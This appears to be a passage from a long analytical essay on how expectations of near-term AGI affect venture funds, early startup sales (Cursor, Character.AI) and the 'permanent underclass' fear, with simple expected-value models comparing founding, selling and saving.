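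Funds don't seem to have become shorter. At the Andreessen Horowitz discussion in September 2026, Aram Verdiyan, who invests in venture funds for Accolade Partners, still described a ten-year lock-up. Some firms have made exceptions for AI labs, though. Menlo Ventures first invested in Anthropic in 2023, when the lab had no revenue. To lead a later round at a valuation of $18 billion, Menlo raised a fund of more than $500 million just for Anthropic. It had to ask institutions such as state pension funds for money without showing them Anthropic's financial forecasts, and for 30 to 45 days Matt Murphy, the partner in charge, feared the fundraising would fail. Three of the limited partners have each made more than $1 billion at the latest valuation, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic早期投资人马特·墨菲复盘零收入阶段投资，称多数大模型实验室难有好结局* (2026) ("Early Anthropic investor Matt Murphy looks back, and says most model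 labs won't end well"). Anthropic publicly filed to list its shares in October 2026, so these investors may be able to collect the money well before a normal fund would have ended.

Wolfe noted that limited partners will back AI labs even if they won't back a prediction that AGI ruins everything else. Menlo's fund fits that view, but Murphy doesn't think its success will be easy to repeat. He expects most of the 70 or more newer labs to end badly, though many have raised around $1 billion in their Series A rounds.

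Follow-on rounds can now come very quickly. Grady told Boston College that the valuations of seven startups Sequoia had recently backed rose by an average of about 31 times within a month (Beliūnas). One company could account for most of that average. If its valuation rose 200-fold, the other six would need to have risen less than threefold on average. A higher valuation also doesn't give limited partners their money back, since it is only the price a new investor paid for some of the shares, and the exit may still be years away.

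Early share sales turn valuations into cash. In a *secondary* sale, existing shareholders sell to new investors, and the company receives nothing. SaaStr discussed a case with $170 million of these sales before the Series C, a round the typical startup reaches after about six years. Wharton Magazine expects secondary sales to let early investors take money out while AI companies have few opportunities for a full exit. Investors may sell because they fear AGI, but high prices are a simpler motive. The AI market was hot in 2026, and *When to Sell, Next Wave in AI, the Follow-On Trap* (Retterath, 2026) covers research on why venture firms sell in such markets.

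Some investors have also changed what they look for. Michael Collins, who runs Alumni Ventures, requires every deal to be "AI-first and AI-proof" (Collins, 2026, *5 Things I Believe About the Future of AI*). An investor writing in Fortune (2026) now prefers several bets within one industry to a single large bet on an AI company. Spreading the money protects the investor if one startup's product becomes generic, but not if AGI makes all of the products generic at once.

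Limited partners have begun to hear about AGI. Sequoia gets most of its money from universities, foundations and other nonprofits, and Grady told Boston College's committee that AGI had arrived in November 2025. In October 2026, Alumni Ventures, which raises money from individuals, held a webinar on preparing a venture portfolio for AGI (Alumni Ventures' *Investing for a Post-AGI World* (2026)). Both presentations came from firms with funds to promote. A limited partner demanding a shorter fund or an earlier payout because of AGI would be much stronger evidence of a change.

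A bet on a short timeline can lose heavily before anyone knows whether the timeline is right. The investor letter from Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, predicts "full-on superintelligence in 2028", but the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). It would have to gain 186% to recover. One advantage of a venture fund's long lock-up is that limited partners can't withdraw their money after a terrible quarter and force the managers to sell.

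A founder who takes venture capital is partly bound by the fund's schedule. Investors with a new fund may want to wait for a much larger exit in the 2030s, while those near the end of a fund may be eager to sell. Investors often have the right to block a sale, so a founder who expects AGI soon should find out before taking the money whether they would approve a good early offer. This is especially important if the founder agrees with the investor Elad Gil that many AI companies should consider selling within 12 to 18 months.

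## Elad Gil's advice to sell within 12 to 18 months

Gil sold a startup to Twitter and later invested early in Airbnb, Stripe and OpenAI. In April 2026 he published *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, a list of short observations, some of which he thought were "probably wrong". One advised founders of successful AI companies to seriously consider an exit within the next 12 to 18 months, because they might never get a better price. The 18 months end in October 2027.

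Gil has interests on both sides of startup sales. He backed young AI companies such as Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and he is an investor in or adviser to OpenAI and SpaceX, which can afford to buy startups.

### The comparison with the internet boom

Gil says roughly 2,000 companies went public during the internet boom of 1995 to 2001, and only a dozen or two survived. He expects most AI companies to fail too, and thinks the market, competition and adoption will turn against even those whose revenue is climbing now. In *Elad Gil, Consigliere to Empire Builders*, an interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss from the same week, he says that 90% to 99% of companies fail in every technology boom, citing Detroit's early carmakers, smartphone apps and cryptocurrency.

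He also told Ferriss that a company's value usually peaks for six to twelve months, while its product matters, its sales are growing and nothing has gone wrong yet. He said founders should treat slowing growth as a warning sign and sell, unless their company is one of the few that will still be important in ten years. Those companies, which in his view include OpenAI and Anthropic, should never sell.

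Gil suggests a few tests for companies that build on other people's models. A better model should make the product much better without making it unnecessary. The product should cover several connected tasks, and customers should have built it so deeply into their work that removing it would be painful. Private data can help too, though he thinks people overrate it.

His survival figure is a rough estimate, and it counts a company as dead even if somebody bought it at a good price. The founders of those 2,000 companies could also sell shares once they had listed, usually after a few months' wait, and many presumably did. The later collapse hurt the people who still owned the shares. That supports Gil's advice to sell but is weak evidence about when, since a founder who sold everything in 1996 missed most of the boom.

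The survival rate also leaves out how much the survivors are worth. Amazon listed during the boom, and its market value was about $2.5 trillion in June 2026, according to Newcomer's *Cursor Investors Set for Epic Payout from Musk's Juggernaut*. Divided among the 2,000 companies, that is $1.25 billion each. Someone who owned shares in all of them might have done very well by never selling, but a founder owns a large part of one company, which is very unlikely to do as well as Amazon.

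### Market cycles and AGI

Gil's argument would hold even if AI stopped well short of AGI, since internet companies failed in large numbers for reasons unrelated to AGI. He isn't predicting AGI within 18 months. In the same essay, he expects a shortage of memory chips to limit every lab's computing power for about two years, which may prevent any lab from pulling far ahead until at least 2028. He allows for one exception, a breakthrough that a single lab keeps secret, especially if AI begins to improve itself.

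Even if Gil is right that the chip shortage keeps the labs level with each other, several of them could still reach AGI early, at about the same time. Lifland and colleagues, who also know about the shortage, think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

A founder with a short timeline therefore has two reasons to sell early, the risk of an ordinary crash and the risk of AGI. A founder who sells before a crash can wait for it to pass and start another company cheaply, but one who sells before AGI may never find another company worth starting.

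### How an early exit changes the decision to found

Suppose that, without AGI, a founder would make $6 million on average by selling a company in year ten, or $3 million by selling it in year four. The founder could instead take a job that pays $300,000 a year for ten years. AGI would end the job and make the company worthless, so the retained value, r, is zero. The founder can take the same job after selling the company.

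| Plan | Expected income without AGI | Expected income if the median time to AGI is five years |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job for ten years | $3.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Found a company and sell it in year ten | $6.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Found a company, sell it in year four, then take the job | $4.8 million | $2.4 million |

Without AGI, the founder should hold the company for ten years. If the median time to AGI is five years, holding for ten years becomes the worst of the three plans and selling in year four the best. A founder who considers only the ten-year plan would then turn down a company worth starting.

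But the early sale needs a buyer, and one who expects AGI as soon as the founder does will offer less than $3 million. Jordan Fisher doubted quick sales for the same reason. In this example the price can fall a fair amount, because founding and selling early beats the job as long as the average price in year four is above $1.6 million.

The same arithmetic gives the lowest price a founder should accept in year four, as a share of what the company would be worth in year ten without AGI. That share is 44% if the median time to AGI is five years and the company would be worth nothing afterward (r = 0). It rises to 66% if the median is ten years instead, or to 72% if the median stays at five years but the company would keep half its value after AGI. Discounting, which is not included here, would lower all three percentages.

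Some buyers can pay more than the founder thinks the company is worth, even if they agree with the founder about AGI. A lab may be able to use a startup's engineers or customers to reach AGI sooner, or to earn more from it. The company's r would then be higher if the lab owned it than if the founder did.

### What a founder gives up by selling

Suppose a buyer offers $100 million for a company that has a 1% chance of becoming one of Gil's survivors and will otherwise be worth nothing. Refusing the offer pays off on average only if a survivor is worth more than $10 billion, or 100 times the offer. If the founder has to wait ten years, the median time to AGI is five years and r is zero, that threshold rises to 400 times the offer.

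A founder may have good reasons to expect better odds than 1%. At a one-in-five chance of survival, the company needs to grow only fivefold, or twentyfold if we include the same risk of AGI. If r is one, the risk of AGI makes no difference and fivefold is enough. Gil's exception for the strongest companies makes sense on these numbers, but it is hard to apply because nearly every founder with a fast-growing company can believe it qualifies. His tests help a little, but they were designed for ordinary competition, and AGI is harder to withstand because it could help customers switch.

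The coding assistant Cursor shows how expensive an early sale can be. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led its Series A at a valuation of $400 million and later invested at $2.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Thrive Poised to Gain From SpaceX’s Cursor Bid* (2026). The company eventually sold for $60 billion, 150 times the first valuation and 24 times the second. Its founders would have owned a larger percentage earlier, so selling then would have cost them somewhat less than those multiples imply, but still most of their eventual fortune.

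### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had owned his AI lab xAI since February 2026. On 21 April it announced that it would either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for joint work. Granda (2026), in *SpaceX x Cursor*, calculates that the $60 billion price was 30 times Cursor's annualized revenue, then $2 billion, and twice its valuation five months earlier.

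Cursor had an alternative to selling, since it was reportedly hours away from raising $2 billion from investors at a $50 billion valuation, according to Futurum Group's *Why SpaceX-Cursor Works for Both* (2026). Microsoft had considered buying the company but decided not to bid. The $60 billion sale therefore depended on one unusually eager buyer.

SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor in June, a few days after listing its shares, and the purchase took effect on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. SpaceX had stressed Cursor's wide reach among expert software engineers, and WTOP (2026) describes the purchase as an attempt to gain an edge over Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor said it wanted SpaceX's computing power to train stronger models that cost less to run. Granda, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, considered the deal an admission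 that xAI was far behind. He also thought Cursor might lose customers, since one of its main attractions was the freedom to choose whichever company's model worked best.

None of the stated reasons involved AGI making Cursor obsolete. But Cursor had the kind of problem Gil warns about. Critics said that it depended too much on Anthropic, couldn't control its costs and would lose its customers to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Newcomer considers these criticisms at least partly true but ultimately unimportant, because Musk badly needed a coding product. If the critics were right, Cursor's founders sold at close to the best possible time. But the company might also have kept growing if they hadn't sold, which is impossible to know now that SpaceX owns it.

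The shareholders did extremely well. Newcomer, using Forbes figures, values each of the four founders' stakes at $2.7 billion and Thrive Capital's at $4.2 billion. Forbes put Andreessen Horowitz's stake at $10 billion, while Bloomberg's sources described it as roughly 10% of the company, or about $6 billion.

All of this came in SpaceX shares. The agreement set the number of shares using SpaceX's average price over the seven trading days before the purchase closed, so the sellers have carried the risk of price changes since then. Employees who had owned shares in a coding startup now owned shares in a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. Fortune (2026) warned before the deal that SpaceX might be paying with vastly overvalued stock. Morningstar's *SpaceX* estimated that a SpaceX share was worth $62, less than half its $135 listing price.

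A founder with a short timeline might prefer to be in that position. SpaceX has a huge number of AI chips and could become more valuable after AGI, so swapping Cursor shares for SpaceX shares may have raised the founders' r. A founder who fears the end of the boom, as Gil does, should want cash instead, because the buyer's shares will probably fall along with everyone else's.

### Google's deal with Character.AI

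Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in 2021. The company offers chatbots that imitate real and fictional characters, and investors in its last funding round valued it at $1 billion. In August 2024, Google rehired both founders and licensed the company's technology. The deal gave the investors $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in that round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. That price implied a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024). Google paid $2.7 billion in total.

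The deal gave investors an exit only three years after the company began, even though Google hadn't bought it. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Founders Rejoin Google in Major Licensing Deal Amid AI Antitrust Concerns* reports talk of a $5 billion valuation the year before, so some investors may have been disappointed, but it turned out to be an excellent time to sell.

About 30 of the 130 or so employees followed the founders to Google. Those who stayed kept the business and stopped developing its own models, relying instead on free ones such as Meta's Llama. Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says the company used Google's money to buy out its investors and shared ownership among the employees.

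A year later, executives were discussing either a sale or a new funding round at a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* (Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau). If the employees could have sold at that price, they would have done well too. But on 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy. Several families had sued it, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or come to harm after using its chatbots (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). It was also still losing a lot of money (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

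At the bankruptcy auction, a company called Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's app, brand and models with a bid of just over $32 million, about 1.3% of the 2024 valuation. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts at 21 million. Disney won a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for another $20 million. The court still has to approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

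In an American bankruptcy, creditors are paid before shareholders, so the employees who became owners in 2024 seem unlikely to get anything. An early exit can therefore make founders and investors rich while leaving the staff with shares in a much weaker company. Anyone who joins a startup that plans to sell early should ask what happens to employees if a buyer wants only the founders.

Character.AI is a poor test of what happens to companies that refuse to sell. It had lost its founders, much of its research team and its own models, and the deal with Google may have caused part of its later decline. Lawsuits over children's deaths also aren't a typical result of a technology cycle. The case does show how quickly a valuation can disappear, because the company went from $2.5 billion to bankruptcy in 26 months. Neither AGI nor a general collapse in demand for chatbots caused this.

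The benefit to Google didn't last long either. It had paid largely to get Shazeer back, according to the Wall Street Journal, as reported in PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*, but OpenAI had hired him away by June 2026.

### The fall in AI shares

AI stocks fell six months after Gil's essay. They lost $5 trillion in the three weeks before 3 November, and for the first time since 2023 hedge funds held a smaller proportion of them than the market did, according to the headline of an article linked in *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price* (Moadel, 2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the main index of chip stocks had fallen by a quarter over October and November.

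SpaceX had traded almost 50% above its listing price in June, at around $200 a share. It fell to $131.16 on 20 November, partly because of reports that its lenders were nervous. On 4 December it was at $131.29 after falling more than 5% again, which 金融界's *美股异动* (2026) ("US stock moves") links to talks about a merger with Tesla. So the general fear about AI explains only part of the drop. If Cursor's sellers received their shares at $200 each and kept them all, their $60 billion in stock was now worth about $39 billion.

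A lower share price makes acquisitions more expensive for a buyer that pays in shares. To pay $60 billion, SpaceX would have had to issue 300 million shares at $200 each, but at $131.29 it would have to issue 457 million, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Borrowing had also become harder. SpaceX raised $32 billion in bonds to lease Nvidia chips, and had to pay unusually high interest on the largest part of that debt. Some lenders reportedly tried to stop Musk from sending the chips into space, where they couldn't recover them if SpaceX failed to pay.

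The largest companies can still afford expensive acquisitions. Gil pointed out to Ferriss that a company worth $3 trillion can pay $30 billion by giving up 1% of itself. Ten or 15 years ago, the most valuable company in the world was worth only about $300 billion. SpaceX's market value was about $2.5 trillion in June, and the later fall in its share price would bring that to roughly $1.6 trillion. One per cent of that is still $16 billion, far more than almost any startup costs. But a board may be less willing to buy a startup when its company's shares have just fallen by a third.

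Whether the fall made waiting a mistake depends on how fast a startup was growing. Suppose buyers pay a multiple of a company's yearly revenue, and that multiple drops by a quarter. A company whose revenue doubled in the meantime still sells for 50% more than before, while one whose revenue grew by 20% sells for 10% less. This supports Gil's advice to watch for slowing growth, but it also means the founders of the fastest-growing startups had little reason to panic in November.

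If hundreds of AI companies follow the advice and look for a buyer before October 2027, buyers can choose among them, which could also lower sale prices. Gil suggests looking beyond the giant technology companies to firms with a strong interest in one industry, such as Thomson Reuters for law and accounting. He also thinks more startups should merge with their closest rivals, as Musk's X.com did with the company behind PayPal. A merger ends a price war, but it usually gives the founders shares in another private company, so they still need an exit.

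### Evidence from more companies

Newcomer calls Cursor's sale by far the largest acquisition payout in the history of venture capital. Most founders will never get an offer like it, and many won't get any offer, which is why Gil tells founders to sell "if they can".

The venture capital data from Kerr and colleagues, which include the internet boom, are a better guide to a typical startup's chances. Just under half of those startups at least returned their investors' money. That is much higher than Gil's survival rate of about 1%, even though his rate covers only companies that were successful enough to go public. The rates differ largely because investors can make a good return on a company that is later acquired, or that fails after they have sold. A founder's chance of a good exit is therefore much better than the chance of building one of the few companies that last for decades.

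But these data don't show whether founders who sold early did better than similar founders who held on. To find out, researchers would need to list the AI startups that received serious offers in 2026, including those that refused, and follow them all for several years. Where buyers paid in shares, researchers would have to value the shares at the price the sellers eventually got for them. The list would be hard to compile because refused offers usually stay private, and the founders who talk about them tend to be those who were right to refuse.

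A founder can still prepare for an early sale without committing to accept one. It helps to find out whether the investors would approve a sale, and to settle early how much of the price must be in cash and how the staff will share in it. Preparing takes little effort, and it keeps open the plan that did best in the example with a five-year median.

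## The belief that this is the last chance to build wealth

Selling early appeals most to founders who doubt that anyone will be able to get rich after AGI. Many people in Silicon Valley call this fear the *permanent underclass*. The argument is that once machines can do all paid work, people without wealth will have no way to earn any, while those who already have it will live off it forever. "This is the last chance to build generational wealth," Sheridan Clayborne, a young man in the AI startup scene, told the San Francisco Standard in autumn 2025. Tim Higgins quoted him in a Wall Street Journal column, republished by To Vima, as a fair summary of the local mood.

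### Where the idea came from

The argument owes much to L Rudolf L's blog post "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition", reposted on a discussion forum in December 2024 as *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Rudolf begins by noting that rich people struggle to turn money into results, because talented people are scarce, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful.

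AI that replaces human labour would let anyone with enough computing power run a copy of the best researcher or manager. Startups would then lose much of their purpose, which is to let talented people with little money beat rich people with little talent. Rudolf suggests that a venture firm might fund hundreds of startups run entirely by AI, with no founders.

In a note added later, L Rudolf L complained that many readers had taken the post to be mainly about inequality between people, when its main point was that society would have less reason to care about people at all. The post also wasn't meant as advice to get rich. Rudolf wrote that it would be sad if anyone responded by taking a job in quantitative finance, and called the present a great time to do something ambitious.

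The narrower reading spread anyway. In 2025, Chayka wrote in the New Yorker that the permanent underclass was an online joke that reflected a sincere fear. Social media posts claimed that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had called 2025 to 2030 perhaps the last major chance for ordinary people to build wealth, but Higgins pointed out that he never said this. At the end of the year, Trammell and Patel gave the idea a more academic form in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The New York Times published *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026) in April 2026, and by December a writer on the Chinese site Huxiu was calling the permanent underclass a terrifying concept from Silicon Valley.

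### What has to be true

The argument holds only if human labour loses nearly all its market value. Machines have usually made workers more valuable because they needed people to operate them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of hammers, which are worth less when there aren't enough hands to use them. AGI with good robots would do the workers' part too. According to Sun, most economists and AI experts don't expect a permanent underclass, though most economic research suggests that mass automation would reduce workers' bargaining power and share of income.

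Sun also told Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, that people in the industry probably overestimate how easily AI can take over other jobs, because they judge by programming. Programming is unusual in that programmers have published huge amounts of code for models to learn from, do most of their work on a computer, and can check whether a program runs. This is a good reason to expect a later date, but a weak reply to someone who already believes that AGI is five years away. That person still has to explain why customers would stop paying for human teachers and nurses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Sun that society could choose to employ many more of them and pay them much better.

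The belief also assumes that capital will keep its value. Rudolf expects money to remain useful because even enormous abundance is finite, so people will still need prices to divide it up. But Musk has said that money may have no purpose without scarcity, and that people needn't save for retirement. In *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla agrees money won't matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". If Musk is right, people don't need to hurry to build wealth.

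Even if capital as a whole does well, particular assets may not. Chegg, which sold homework help to students, has lost more than 99.5% of its peak market value, according to Huxiu. In the model's terms, its r was close to zero even before AGI. The premise seems reasonable for land, power stations and perhaps a broad collection of shares. It is much weaker for shares in a two-year-old software company, the kind of capital most founders would own.

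The claim that everyone's relative wealth will freeze depends on all capital earning similar returns. Scott Alexander explained the reasoning in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a January 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone's money will grow at the same rate, and a person ten times richer than a neighbour will stay ten times richer. Trammell and Patel instead expect, in Patel's summary, that the descendants of the "most patient and sophisticated" of today's AI investors will end up controlling the galaxies. If skill and patience still matter, people's relative wealth can change.

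People's relative wealth can change even if everyone earns the same return, because they spend different amounts. Suppose everyone earns 20% a year. A rich person who spends half of that return grows 10% richer each year, while a thrifty neighbour who spends a tenth of it grows 18% richer. If the rich person starts with ten times as much, the neighbour catches up in about 33 years. In practice the rich tend to save a larger share of their income than the poor, so the gap is more likely to widen, but that would be growing inequality rather than a freeze in relative wealth.

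Finally, the belief is true only if nobody redistributes the wealth. Rudolf relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, which found that large reductions had come from war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and hardly ever from deliberate political choice. Governments also have selfish reasons to keep their workers educated and prosperous, and those reasons would disappear if AI did the work. But Alexander thinks voters may become much keener on wealth taxes once the economy no longer needs rich people in order to grow, and he calls this "pretty likely".

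The evidence from 2026 on whether AI's gains will be shared is mixed. In polls that the Democratic strategist David Shor presented to AI workers, 79% of voters worried that the government had no plan to protect workers. A guaranteed job was popular, but a universal basic income wasn't. OpenAI has proposed a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies, but it wouldn't name any legislation it supports, and in 2025 it removed the cap on its investors' profits (all from Sun). Trammell and Patel consider a global, progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. The economist Brian Albrecht points out in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that the claim about inequality is separate from the one about wages. A founder can therefore accept that labour will become worthless and still expect to live comfortably without getting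 rich first.

### What founders and students say

Sun (2026) writes in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* that her New York Times essay drew on more than 50 interviews. People told her more alarming things in private than they would say on the record. But she later told Truex that the permanent underclass is in many ways a meme, and that she wouldn't call it a common, sincere belief among most people in Silicon Valley. The idea still affects what they do. People in their twenties tell her they have to take a certain job because they "gotta escape the permanent underclass".

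She quotes Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder who left Stanford. He said it was only a matter of time before GPT-7 "eats all software", after which nobody could build a software company. He called 2026 a person's "last chance to be a part of the innovation". Jordan Fisher used the same imaginary model to warn founders away from products that customers could soon make for themselves. If Kadadi is right about GPT-7, a software company started now has an r near zero, so his forecast is a reason to hurry only for someone who can sell before GPT-7 comes out.

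Some people have a definite sum in mind. *The Permanent Grind Class* reports how much money the writer's friends thought it would take to escape. The minimum seemed to be $10 million. One friend said $50 million, to provide homes for parents and siblings as well. Another said more than $20 million, partly because a school that teaches with AI costs over $75,000 a year. The piece compares these friends to Calvinists, who believed that God had already chosen whom to save and worked hard to reassure themselves that they were among the chosen.

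Other young founders are in just as much of a hurry for more ordinary reasons. In *Always on*, published by the venture firm First Round in November 2026, Martins (2026) interviewed three of them. Max Brodeur-Urbas, who started the agent company Gumloop at 24, said his worst fear was regretting an opportunity he hadn't taken. He thinks the work of automating tasks that everyone hates is "up for grabs" now and won't be later. Adit Abraham left Google at 24 to start Reducto, which extracts data from documents. He says that competing for a deal feels like fighting over one little nugget, although the opportunity is much larger than any one company. Founders had these worries about rivals long before anyone expected AGI.

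The third, Yash Patil, spent two years at OpenAI and started Applied Compute at 22. At 23, he has agreed to sell it to Palo Alto Networks for $4.5 billion in shares. Someone trying to escape the underclass would hope for roughly this outcome, but it is weak evidence of the odds. All three companies had raised at least $70 million, and a venture firm looking for founders to invest in has little reason to interview those who failed.

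Students have left university over AGI too, though not always to make money. Landymore reported in Futurism that Alice Blair dropped out of MIT because she feared AGI might kill her before she could graduate. In the same article, Nikola Jurković was more concerned about AI cutting careers short. If AI is going to take over someone's profession by the end of the decade, each year at university takes away one of the few years they could have practised it. That is an argument for starting work early, but it supports taking a job as much as starting a company.

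### What the counts show

Nobody seems to have counted how many students dropped out, or how many founders started companies, because of AGI, and the existing figures measure other things. Zhou and Cohen report that students and recent graduates made up 30% of the founders in Y Combinator's winter 2024 batch, up from 10% two years earlier. But that batch finished months before Rudolf published the essay, and the lower cost of building a product could explain the increase just as well. The share also depends on whom Y Combinator chose to admit.

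The fear of losing work to AI is also older than the phrase. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), half of 326 students were concerned that AI would harm their job prospects. But worrying about a first job is different from believing that one's class position is about to become permanent, and not everyone who believes that starts a company. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures said engineers outside the richest AI companies were asking whether to start a company, whether it was too late to join Anthropic or OpenAI, and which share price would rise tenfold next (The Decoder's *AI made a tiny slice of Silicon Valley filthy rich*).

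### Replies to the fear

Alexander returned to the subject in January 2026 with *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He compares futures in which AI kills everyone to a vast ocean, and futures in which everyone has more than they need to a vast continent. Between them is a "tiny shoreline" where a few oligarchs own everything. Money earned now makes a decisive difference only on the shoreline. Even there, he jokes, ordinary people will be fine, because Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and a tenth of several galaxies would give everyone a moon.

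He doesn't estimate how wide the shoreline is, but multiplication partly supports him. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument only 24%. The premises aren't independent, since a government that no longer needs workers is also less likely to share wealth with them, so the figure should be higher. Even 24% is a risk most people would insure their house against.

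Alexander's other argument is that if these are the last years in which anyone can get rich, they are also the last in which anyone can change the world, because people who can change the world can usually find someone to pay them for it. He thinks it would be a waste to spend such years making business software for fear of ending up in the underclass, and later explained in *Open Thread 415* that he had hoped to make people think bigger. His argument is a reason to choose a company, charity or work of art that would be worth remembering, but not a reason to avoid founding a company.

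Other critics doubt that wealth would protect its owners at all. One points to the senators of ancient Rome, who reduced many free citizens to dependent farm workers and then lost power to the soldiers who had enforced the arrangement. By the eighth century, the senators had disappeared as a ruling class almost everywhere in the western empire. AI could take power from the wealthy in the same way, or a small group that controlled AI could seize everyone else's property, starting with the conspicuously rich. The Huxiu essay makes a similar argument about European aristocrats, whose privileges had seemed permanent until industrial warfare arrived.

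These examples count against the word "permanent", but a fall that takes centuries wouldn't comfort someone who is at the bottom throughout. The critic who uses the Roman example also concedes that some money is mostly better than none. The argument is strongest against people who would do something they consider harmful, such as speeding up dangerous AI, in return for security that money may not provide.

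The software engineer and writer swyx accepts that AI will widen the gaps between people but denies that anyone is stuck. In *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*, he lists eight ways AI helps people move up. For example, they can learn English, programming and AI engineering faster than ever, start an online company more easily, and increase its revenue faster. Anish Acharya, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, calls the permanent underclass an absurd, dark fantasy. He argues that opportunity is more widely spread than in earlier booms, with about 20 influential companies at each layer of the AI industry, and that hospitals still want to hire radiologists (IT之家's *硅谷知名风投A16z合伙人：AI不会制造“永久底层阶级”* (2026), "Noted A16z partner says AI won't create a 'permanent underclass'").

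Both swyx and Acharya describe a world in which human work still pays. Rudolf agrees that AI currently helps entrepreneurs, but expects this to end when AI can do the entrepreneur's job as well. So swyx and Acharya have good answers for a person who feels left behind in 2026, but they don't answer the prediction about what happens after AGI. This is partly because "underclass" now has two meanings. IT之家 defines it as people who may fall permanently behind because they never joined a leading AI lab or learned to use the latest tools, which is much milder than the fate Rudolf predicts.

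### Founding compared with saving and investing

Suppose all four premises hold and AGI will arrive in exactly five years. A person who will have $100,000 in other savings by then could take a well-paid job and invest $150,000 at the end of each year, which would add $863,000 at a 7% return. Or they could start a company that pays them just enough to live on and gives them some chance of selling their shares for $20 million before AGI. If they don't sell in time, the shares are worth nothing.

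Someone who wants the highest average wealth should found the company if the chance of success is above 4.3%, since 4.3% of $20 million is about $863,000. But most people are *risk averse*, which means that they would accept a lower average in return for more certainty. An extra million dollars changes the life of a person with $100,000 far more than that of a person with $20 million. One common way to express this is to treat every doubling of wealth as equally valuable, so that the value of wealth rises with its logarithm. With amounts in millions of dollars, the chance of success p that makes the two plans equally good is then the solution to

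p × ln(20.1) + (1 − p) × ln(0.1) = ln(0.963)

which is 43%. The table gives the answer for several attitudes to risk.

| What the person cares about | Other savings | Chance of $20 million needed to prefer founding |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth | $100,000 | 4% |
| Every doubling is equally valuable | $3 million | 12% |
| Every doubling is equally valuable | $100,000 | 43% |
| Each doubling is worth half as much as the one before | $100,000 | 90% |
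| Only whether they reach $10 million | $100,000 | Any chance at all |

As a rough guide to the odds, 6% of the venture-backed startups in Kerr and colleagues' data returned more than five times their investors' money. By Walker's medians, a typical startup that reaches Series B takes about five years to get there. A strong founder might have a 4% chance of making $20 million in that time, but hardly anybody has a 43% chance. People who already have a few million dollars can afford the risk much more easily than people with small savings, who have the most to fear from falling into the underclass.

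People who believe this is their last chance to build wealth should be more cautious about starting a company. Judging by Manso's data, a failed founder can normally go back to a job at little lasting cost, which is a large part of the case for trying. But if AGI will make labour worthless in five years, a founder who fails after four has only one year left to save. If the government gave everyone the equivalent of $900,000 after AGI, the required chance of success would fall from 43% to 20%, but people would also have less reason to be afraid.

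Founding looks best to people who believe in an escape sum, an amount of wealth that would keep them out of poverty after AGI. To reach $10 million in five years, an employee would have to save $1.74 million a year, so for almost everyone a startup's small chance is better than none. But the premises don't imply that an escape sum exists. If all capital earns the same return, a person with $1 million will always have a tenth as much as a person with $10 million, and no amount in between is a threshold. In one of Alexander's examples, money grows a thousandfold in the first year after AGI. The employee's savings of almost $1 million would become almost $1 billion, and even the failed founder's $100,000 would become $100 million. Neither would be poor, though somebody richer might still outbid them for a house in San Francisco.

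An employee also has to decide what to buy. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of an essay by Trammell and Patel, explains their worry that the best AI investments are increasingly private and closed to ordinary savers. That could favour founders, and it certainly favours staff at AI labs, who receive such shares as part of their pay. The problem eased a little in 2026, when SpaceX listed its shares and Anthropic filed to do the same. Alexander recommends index funds, which hold small amounts of many companies, because picking the winners of a technological revolution is hard. IBM didn't end up dominating computing, nor Yahoo the internet. An index fund can fall sharply just before AGI, so the 7% in the example isn't guaranteed. But the fund is very unlikely to lose all its value, as most startups do.

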